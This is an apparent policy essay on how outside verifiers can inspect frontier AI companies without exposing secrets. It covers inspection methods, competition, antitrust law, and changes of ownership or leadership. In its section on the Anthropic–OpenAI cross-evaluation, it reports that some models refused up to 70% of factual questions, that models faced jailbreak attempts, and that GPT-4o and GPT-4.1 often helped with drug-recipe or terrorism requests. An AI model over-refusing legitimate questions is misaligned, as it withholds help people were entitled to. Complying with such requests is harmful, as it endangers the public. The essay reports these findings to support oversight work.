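An evaluator can test a model over the internet without knowing where its chips are. But inspectors who enter a data center may see information that has little to do with the model's behavior and would be very useful to a rival or a saboteur.

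| What inspectors might see | What it could reveal | A way to limit this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and type of chips | How large a model the company could train, and how quickly | Publish only whether the total is below an agreed limit |
| Network layout | How the company divides a training run among its chips, and which connections are critical | Let inspectors trace a few randomly chosen cables |
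| Customers' workloads | Who rents computing power, how much and for what | Report only whether each job belongs to a permitted category |
| Guards, cameras, locks and power supply | How someone could break in or cause an outage | Keep inspectors to an agreed route |

The number of chips is especially awkward to disclose because an inspector may need the same figure that a rival wants. If a data center runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector could use this total to check whether the company stayed within a limit on training compute, and a rival could use it to estimate the size of the company's next model.

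Data centers may also hold several parties' secrets. A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer often serves banks, hospitals and other developers. The developer can agree to an inspection of its own training run, but it can't consent for the other customers. The cloud company would have to separate those customers' machines or change its contracts with them. Even then, it might not want inspectors from a foreign government to learn how it protects the building.

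### Rooms, devices and cooling-off periods

The simplest protection is to have evaluators work on the company's computers, as METR does at Anthropic and as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Files stay off the evaluators' own systems, which may be easier to hack, and the company can record what the evaluators open. But those records could reveal what an evaluator suspects or which employee sent a document. Using company computers also doesn't prevent evaluators from remembering what they read.

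Patent lawsuits offer a stricter approach. Companies often have to show their source code to people working for a rival. The federal court for Northern California has a model order under which those people read the code in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or transmit anything. AI companies could apply the same rules when verifiers read sensitive documents, and leave interviews private.

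A secure room is less suitable for a large investigation. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had about 1,300 transcripts by their last visit and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, so they would have made little progress on a computer without them. A company could install analysis tools in the room, but the evaluators would then have to trust the company's installation.

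The patent order also bars people who have seen certain secrets from helping to write patents in the same field for two years after the case ends. A cooling-off period for AI evaluators would temporarily keep them from working with a rival developer. California law would probably prevent a company from enforcing one against an individual who took a job at another developer. The state's courts are more lenient about restrictions between businesses, so a company could more easily enforce an evaluation group's agreement not to assign the same people to a rival.

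Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would reduce leaks, but it would make good evaluators much harder to find. Few people know how to assess frontier AI, and some of the most useful evaluators have seen how several companies work. The limit would also make evaluators more dependent on the company that admitted them.

In an attested answer, the company formally confirms a fact without having to show the documents behind it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo uses such statements for information from employees. Readers still depend on the company's word, but a precise false statement is easier to punish than a vague one, particularly if investors relied on it. Attested answers suit narrow questions, such as whether anyone switched off a monitoring system in March, but they can't help with problems the evaluator didn't think to ask about.

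### Proofs that reveal only the result

Some methods aim to let a verifier confirm a fact without seeing the secret behind it. For example, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to show that two warheads match without revealing their design.

Inspectors would send neutrons through each warhead into a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host would secretly load each detector with a count equal to a fixed total minus the number of neutrons it should receive from a genuine warhead. If the warhead was genuine, every detector would show the same total, so the inspectors would learn nothing about its shape. The inspectors would choose at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead, so a host that loaded false counts to hide a fake would risk exposure.

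Cryptographers can do something similar for AI. A company publishes a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer. This would stop a company from passing off another model's answers as those of the model under review. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are probably much larger, and proving that a company trained one in a certain way would require far more computation.

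Checking samples of a training run would take less computing than repeating all of it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are using, and that companies keep enough information about their training runs to show how they produced those weights. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched. If the company agreed to run these checks on a secure computer that both sides trusted, the inspectors would need to learn only whether each part passed.

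Suppose a company has misreported 1% of the segments in a training run. If inspectors repeat n randomly chosen segments, their chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^n. With 100 segments it is about 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%, however long the run was. But sampling works only on the runs and chips inspectors know about. Shavit therefore also wanted governments to track chip sales, so that no one could secretly collect enough chips for a large training run.

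Secure chips could provide another kind of proof, called remote attestation. The chip signs a statement about which software it is running, using a secret key inside the hardware. A verifier could then have approved test software examine the weights and release only the result. But the company under inspection has the chip in its own building. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that some Intel server processors use to sign these statements. Inspectors would also need seals, cameras or other protection against tampering.

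*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, recommends combining methods so that a cheater would have to defeat several of them. The paper identifies six largely independent approaches to checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI without exposing confidential information. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. People and devices might each detect violations that the other misses. For example, an engineer might report a hidden data center that no chip monitor covered.

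Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but they caution that many of the technologies don't yet exist or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. They also want safeguards against governments abusing the monitoring to gain power.

Result-only methods need a question that a computer or measuring device can answer. Whether a training run exceeded a limit could be such a question, if governments agree on how to count. But METR had to weigh interviews, benchmarks and its own doubts about bottlenecks to judge whether AI will keep accelerating Anthropic's research, so a cryptographic proof could not have replaced the evidence Anthropic redacted.

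## Competitive pressure

Even a company that is sure a verifier would leak nothing may refuse a review because it could slow the company down. A review takes time, computing power and the attention of senior staff, and a rival that skips it may release its model first.

How much ground a company loses to rivals during outside testing depends largely on whether it delays the release until the results are in. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if rival models were level with the company's at the start of a four-week test, they could handle tasks about 17% longer by the end. The company can shorten the delay by running outside tests alongside its own or while engineers prepare the launch. Evaluators who study past incidents or internal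 records needn't delay a release at all, but they take up staff time, and the people who can answer their questions may be the ones building the next model.

### Why both companies may stay closed

Suppose two equally matched AI companies must each decide whether to give outside verifiers access. The table shows one company's payoffs, using invented numbers.

| | Rival opens up | Rival stays closed |
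| --- | --- | --- |
| Company opens up | 3 | 0 |
| Company stays closed | 4 | 1 |

If two rival AI companies both give outside verifiers access, the public trusts both, neither falls behind, and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one gives access, it gets 0, while its rival releases first and gets 4. If neither does, each gets 1. Each company therefore does better by withholding access whatever its rival does, so both withhold it, even though both would be better off if both granted it.

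Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to slowing AI development, which hurts a company much more than admitting verifiers does.

Now suppose customers or regulators reduce a company's payoff by 2 if it is the only one that refuses access. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than it would get if both companies granted access, so mutual access becomes stable. Mutual refusal is also stable, because nobody penalizes a company whose rival refuses too, and granting access alone would still reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

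The outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. If a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will open up, its expected payoff is 3p from opening up and 1 + p from staying closed, so it opens up only if p is more than one half. With a penalty of 4, a probability of just over one quarter would be enough.

Simultaneous pledges can make each company more confident that the other will open up, although either may still deliver less than it pledged. A shared standard makes a shortfall easier to notice because it defines what counts as open. A rule for all companies removes the need for this confidence. For example, if a regulator subtracts 2 from every closed company's payoff, two closed companies get −1 each instead of 1, and opening up is better whatever the rival does.

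A company can also open up first. If being the only closed company carries a penalty, a rival that sees this gets 3 by opening up and 2 by staying closed, so it will follow. Without the penalty, the rival would stay closed and get 4. The example leaves out differences between companies, which matter in practice. For instance, a company with a three-month lead can spend one month on a review and still release first.

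### Testing time and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the shorter window "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Automated tools can fit more testing into a day than testers could in 2023, so a shorter test isn't always worse, but they don't give human experts more time to follow up on strange results.

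When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the update, OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than the testing times, because OpenAI stated in its policy that a rival's conduct could change its safeguards.

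In 2025, some safety documents also came out after the models they described. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. About three weeks later, it published the model card, which describes a model's tests and limits. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. People were using both models before outsiders could read about any tests, though the delays don't prove that either company skipped them.

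The record since then is mixed. In late 2025 OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was two to three weeks, which is at least longer than a few days. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other. This time the safety documents were available almost at once, and Transformer's *Going in blind* quoted from both the next day.

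Those documents also revealed a problem that longer testing alone wouldn't have solved. Opus 4.6 had "saturated" Anthropic's hacking tests, meaning they could no longer track its progress. To judge whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic needed harder tests, but a company in a close race has less time to build them.

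Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and slowed other development after the Hugging Face breach. So a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least after a serious incident. By October the companies were releasing products quickly again. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a new Claude model and a new ChatGPT interface on October 7, and a Google workplace agent the next day.

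Release dates alone don't show how long outside evaluators had access to a model. Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing, for every major model, how many days evaluators had access before release and whether they had the final version.

### How fast rivals matched Anthropic

Competition can lead companies to grant access as well as withhold it. When Amodei made Anthropic's evaluator pledge on September 12, 2026, Altman called it "a great idea" the same day and said "we will do the same", according to International Business Times.

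Anthropic went first without waiting for anyone to agree, but Amodei said steps beyond Anthropic's own commitments would require coordination across the industry, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He evidently thought being the only company to open up to verifiers would put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage than being the only one to slow down. If so, the prisoner's dilemma is a better description of the race to build AI than of decisions about verifiers.

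OpenAI matched the promise within hours but took nine weeks to sign its first agreements, which offered less than Altman had pledged. In the meantime, it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this.

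Other companies expressed support for embedded evaluators but did not sign contracts with any. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), the researchers' September letter on evaluators' independence, cited posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as calls for embedding outside organizations. By late November, only Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly announced embedded evaluators. xAI's Elon Musk gave up little by expressing support, and he had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a major customer of his data centers.

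Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to Amodei without endorsing him. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument is fair, but only for faults that customers notice.

If withholding access from outside verifiers seriously harmed a company, more companies would probably have granted it within ten weeks of the first. OpenAI may have felt more pressure than Meta or Google because people compare it directly with Anthropic.

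The forum's letter asked all frontier companies to embed several evaluation organizations, with access equivalent to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It cited AEF-1, an existing set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of what companies could standardize. Without shared terms, people who want to penalize the company that gives less access may penalize the wrong one.

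### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Rivals can also act as each other's verifiers. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on August 27. They accessed the models through public APIs, with some safety filters outside the models relaxed for the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude graded their behavior, usually without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with requests for help with drug recipes or terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged it. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well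 as Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but OpenAI's reasoning models were better at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

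A competitor has the skill to find faults and, unlike many nonprofits, doesn't depend on the tested company for money, but it has a reason to exaggerate the faults it finds. Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is credible partly because it had no commercial reason to praise a rival's models. Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was about to publish on its models, which may have discouraged unfair criticism but could equally have encouraged politeness.

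The exercise did little to weaken either company's competitive position. The models were already on sale, so the tests didn't delay a release. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the models' private reasoning, and neither company examined the other's training records. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after the testing period, so by the time the public received the report, OpenAI had already begun to replace the models it covered. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said such collaboration was becoming more important, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But a company that wanted this kind of check before release would have to show a competitor its next product, so an independent evaluator is much better suited to pre-release testing.

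Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude between the tests and the reports. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on August 1 that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service by using Claude's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI defended its use of Claude as standard benchmarking and safety work. Anthropic said it would keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", The Decoder reported.

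Anthropic's exception for safety tests shows that two companies can compete fiercely and still let each other run them. But safety testing is hard to separate from product development. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and writing, and also on prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse. Such tests can reveal a danger in Claude and also help OpenAI improve its own product. Anthropic decides how to classify them, so OpenAI's access as a tester depends on its rival's goodwill.

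### Antitrust law and joint promises

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing that they will all grant verifiers access, but US law restricts agreements between competitors. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

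An agreement to admit verifiers doesn't by itself limit what anyone sells, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The antitrust risk grows if companies also agree to hold back products depending on what the verifiers find. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways for developers to stop work on a type of model after one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the first three and of legal duties to stop.

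| How developers coordinate | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| All agree to pause under certain conditions | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failure still holds back another's product |
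| The law requires them to stop | Largely gone, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding for their services would endanger public safety. Companies can owe three times the damage they caused if they lose an antitrust suit, so their lawyers may advise against an agreement that would probably survive in court.

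Joint testing is easier to defend under antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that a US law on joint research could guarantee that well-designed safety projects are judged under the rule of reason and could limit damages, though it excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models because they feared regulators' scrutiny. Wanting to hide unreleased models from a competitor would explain this equally well.

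In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver.

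Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement would help companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on release dates. The antitrust agencies withdrew more general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that they had not yet replaced it.

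A European case suggests how AI companies could design a joint standard for evaluator access. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could agree on the minimum access each would give evaluators and still compete by offering more, but an agreement not to exceed that minimum would restrict competition as the carmakers' agreement did.

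Antitrust law makes it hard for companies to jointly promise to delay releases, but it is a weak reason to refuse verifiers, because a company can admit evaluators and wait for their report on its own, and Congress can require every company to do so. The mandatory national rules that OpenAI has called for could include outside checks, so that a careful company wouldn't lose customers to an American rival that skipped them.

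### Verifiers from a rival country

An American rule wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that doesn't sell in the US, so American companies could still argue that the checks help a foreign competitor. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause reflect this problem. According to Felstead, they include several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions, and each verifying that the others have stopped.

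Companies in rival countries may not accept each other's verifiers. A Chinese company could suspect an American evaluator of working for US intelligence, and an American company would have the same worry about a Chinese evaluator. If each admits only verifiers from its own country, both may be completely open without either believing that the other is. In the example with the penalty of 2, each would stay closed as long as it thought the other was probably closed. Customers couldn't fix this, because they wouldn't know which company to penalize.

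Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programs, found one solution in 1991 by creating a joint agency, ABACC. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear sites, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, so each inspector's country has an interest in a careful inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the sites, which reassures other countries that the two aren't covering for each other.

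The US and China could have mixed teams check AI developers, much as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and include members from a third country to reassure everyone else. But Argentina and Brazil had been improving their relations for years before they let each other's inspectors in, and those inspectors mainly had to account for nuclear material. AI evaluators would need to see much more of what the companies compete over.

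For now, American evaluators can test China's open-weight models without asking permission, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither side can check what the other is training.

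## Changes of owner, leader or government

An AI company that has admitted verifiers may reverse that decision when someone else takes charge. A new owner or chief executive may care less about outside trust, worry more about secrets or need to save money. If nothing obliges them to continue access, they can end it even though the verifiers did nothing wrong.

How easily a newcomer can end it depends on what the access rests on.

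| What the access rests on | Example | What a new owner or chief executive could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An executive's promise | Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" | Drop it at once |
| A company policy | Anthropic's three tiers of access | Rewrite it |
| A contract | Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI | Let it run out |
| A law | The EU's rule that large platforms must share public data with researchers | Comply or risk a fine |

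A company normally remains bound by its contracts when its shares are sold, so a new owner of OpenAI would probably have to let Transluce finish its pilot. But the owner could abandon the broader assessment planned for early 2027 without breaking a contract, because OpenAI and Transluce have only said that they intend to do it.

### Twitter before and after the sale

Twitter is the clearest case of a new owner withdrawing access. From January 2021 it let approved academics search its whole archive of public tweets for free and download up to 10 million tweets a month through its API, which lets other programs request data. Outsiders could then check claims about the platform, such as how many accounts were fake. In the summer of 2022, when Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying the company, his lawyers used Botometer, an Indiana University tool that relied on the API, to argue that a third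 of visible accounts were false or spam.

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022. On February 2, 2023, the company announced that free access to its data would end within a week. It missed that date, but at the end of March it published a price list that offered 10,000 tweets a month for $100, a thousandth of the number academics had been getting for free. Wired reported that large packages started at $42,000 a month. Botometer's developers could no longer afford fresh data, and the tool now works only on accounts they had collected by mid-2023.

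The best measure of the damage is a survey of 167 researchers that September by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. According to Reuters, respondents reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, some without new data. The coalition was campaigning for access, and researchers who had lost it were probably more likely to respond, so the survey doesn't measure what share of all Twitter research stopped. Many respondents also feared that the company, by then called X, would sue them. In July it had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studied hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed that suit in March 2024.

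Musk said scammers were abusing Twitter's free API, and he later complained about AI companies copying tweets to train their models. He had also put about $13 billion of debt on the company to pay for the purchase, just as advertisers were leaving. A sale that leaves a company short of money can end access even if the new owner has no objection to outside scrutiny.

Musk also opened some of Twitter's records. In December 2022 he let a few journalists he chose read internal messages about how the previous managers had moderated posts, and in March 2023 the company published part of the code that recommends tweets. He had little to lose from letting journalists examine his predecessors' decisions. A new head of an AI company might similarly welcome evaluators examining the old management's decisions but be much less open to scrutiny of the new management's.

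### What the law added

In May 2023 Twitter left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, in which platforms had promised to give researchers data. It couldn't opt out of the Digital Services Act. The Commission had put the company under the law's strictest duties in April 2023, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025), and these applied regardless of who owned it.

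On December 5, 2025, after a two-year inquiry, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that researchers could no longer access X's data independently and that X's procedures for granting access were full of obstacles. This had undermined research into several systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its poor archive of advertisements.

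X had 90 working days, or until the spring of 2026, to fix the researchers' access or face further penalties, according to EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). The US government took X's side. In late December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the law's first years. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

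The law gave researchers a right that still applied after the sale, but no fine came until almost three years after free access ended. A doctoral student whose project stalled in 2023 could not have waited that long. An AI evaluator would have even less time, because a company may replace the model being evaluated within months.

### Meta and Reddit, without a sale

Meta closed a similar tool, CrowdTangle, without a change of owner. Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016, and the tool showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were drawing the most likes, comments and shares. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, used it to publish daily lists of the most popular posts with links, and right-wing commentators often filled the top places. In July 2021 he reported that some executives thought the tool was making the company look bad, and that Facebook had broken up the team behind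 it that spring. CrowdTangle's founder, Brandon Silverman, left a few months later. Meta stopped accepting new users in January 2022 and shut the tool down on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes at Meta throughout. The important change was lower in the company, when the tool lost the manager who had argued for it. Embedded evaluators could face the same problem, since they depend on middle managers to answer questions and approve requests. An AI company could keep its chief executive and its policy and still make the evaluators' work much harder by moving one sympathetic manager to another job.

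Reddit also restricted access to its data without a change of owner. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, and it soon cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers relied on. Reddit was preparing to list its shares, which it did in March 2024, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he didn't want to give valuable data to AI companies for free.

The sale of Twitter can't fully explain why it restricted access to its data, because three platforms did so within about 18 months of each other and only one had been sold. All three had realized that AI developers would pay for their data, and Twitter and Meta had both seen researchers publish embarrassing findings. The new owner, Elon Musk, seems to have mattered most to how quickly Twitter acted. It gave a week's notice and offered paid access, while Meta gave five months' notice before closing CrowdTangle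 and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which has some data that CrowdTangle lacked but excludes most news organizations. With only three cases, though, the difference could reflect Musk's personality more than the change of owner itself.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the reorganization in return for written commitments.

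One commitment was that the Safety and Security Committee would remain part of the foundation. The committee can require safety measures at the business, including stopping a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the business's board. A new chief executive therefore couldn't simply abolish the committee, and changing the arrangement would mean dealing with two state governments.

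This makes the committee harder to remove than the evaluators. Its powers cover safety measures and releases, and nothing announced in 2025 obliges OpenAI to give outsiders access. The committee could presumably demand an outside review as a safety measure, but its role in the Transluce pilot depends on a six-week contract. If its members were satisfied with OpenAI's internal tests, they could let outside access lapse without neglecting any stated duty.

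Formal power over a chief executive can also be weak. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. A committee that tried to force a popular chief executive to accept evaluators might fail in the same way. But a new chief executive who ended evaluators' access could face a similar revolt if enough employees valued outside checks.

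### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Listing normally lets outside investors replace directors who put other goals ahead of profit, but Anthropic has made this very difficult.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the founders' voting control could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders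 to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left, the special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which also slow down a takeover.

Verifiers at Anthropic are therefore much safer from a hostile buyer than Twitter's researchers were, but they have less protection if the founders change their minds. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so trustees who take over when the founders leave might run the company well and still see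 little need for METR.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A later board could revise these plans. The statement's main value may be that investors have now read it, because shareholders could sue for being misled if Anthropic told them that evaluators had deep access after quietly ending it. The company could avoid this by ending the access openly.

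A purpose written into a company's charter is harder to drop than a plan. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with enough stock can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. The minimum for an unlisted company is 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $22 billion at Anthropic's offering price. For a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Listing therefore made the duty easier to enforce, though a court would be unlikely to rule that it requires Anthropic to give METR on-site access.

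Investors may still influence Anthropic without controlling its votes. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, The Tech Portal reports. Almost $70 billion of that falls due within a year, which Anthropic can easily pay from the roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it had before the offering. But it can pay the rest only if revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. Because of that dependence, a critical report that delayed a model would cost the company more than it would have in 2025. Employees who own shares would bear some of that cost too.

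Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has more power than most chief executives to keep that promise, but the promise doesn't bind his successors.

So far the listing has not reduced access. METR assessed Anthropic's research while the company was preparing to sell shares, as NDTV reports, and published the results, some of them critical, two weeks before trading began. A company that put its share price first would probably have waited. But METR had to leave out much of its evidence, and a report that AI research is speeding up may have pleased investors more than it worried them. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The level of detail in that analysis will be an early sign of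 whether the company has become more guarded since listing.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Musk ran both companies, so he remained in charge of xAI after the purchase.

Judging by its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI also seems to have given outsiders little access before the deal, so the deal had little to end. xAI did stop answering the survey, beginning with the first edition published after the deal. The reason could be a new legal department at a company preparing its own listing, or only Musk's annoyance at poor grades.

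xAI's earlier history is more informative about what binds an owner. It was founded in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with a duty to consider the public good. By May 2024 it had given up that status, and outsiders learned of it only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. A public purpose in a company's charter gives verifiers little security if one person has the votes to delete it. Anthropic's version is sturdier because the trust, the founders and the employees would have to be overcome or persuaded, and the change would take place in public.

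### A new government at the US institute

A verifier's leadership can also change. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

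Government access widened after the change of administration. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed under Biden in 2024 did not lapse, and OpenAI gave the center early access to ChatGPT Agent the month after the renaming. In May 2026 the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which SpaceX had by then bought. The center also said it had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

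The agreements probably survived because both sides still wanted them. The companies valued the free testing, and few would want to offend a government that buys AI and can restrict its export. The new administration disliked the word "safety" but cared about hackers and weapons. Testing for risks that it cares about less has weaker protection. An agency told to study demonstrable risks may spend little time on whether a model might one day deceive its developers, because that is hard to demonstrate in advance. The verifier can therefore keep its formal access while investigating fewer of the questions that the public needs answered.

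Meta is another example of access growing under new leadership. In June 2025 it put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge of its AI work. Less than a year later it gave METR access to its best internal model for the Frontier Risk Report. Nothing public shows that Wang made the decision, and three competitors took part in the same exercise, which may have mattered more. But like the government's agreements, Meta's case is evidence against assuming that new leaders usually restrict access. People also tend to hear more about withdrawals, because verifiers complain about them, than about access that continues under a new manager.

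### When someone buys the verifier

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole AI ecosystem. Six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators.

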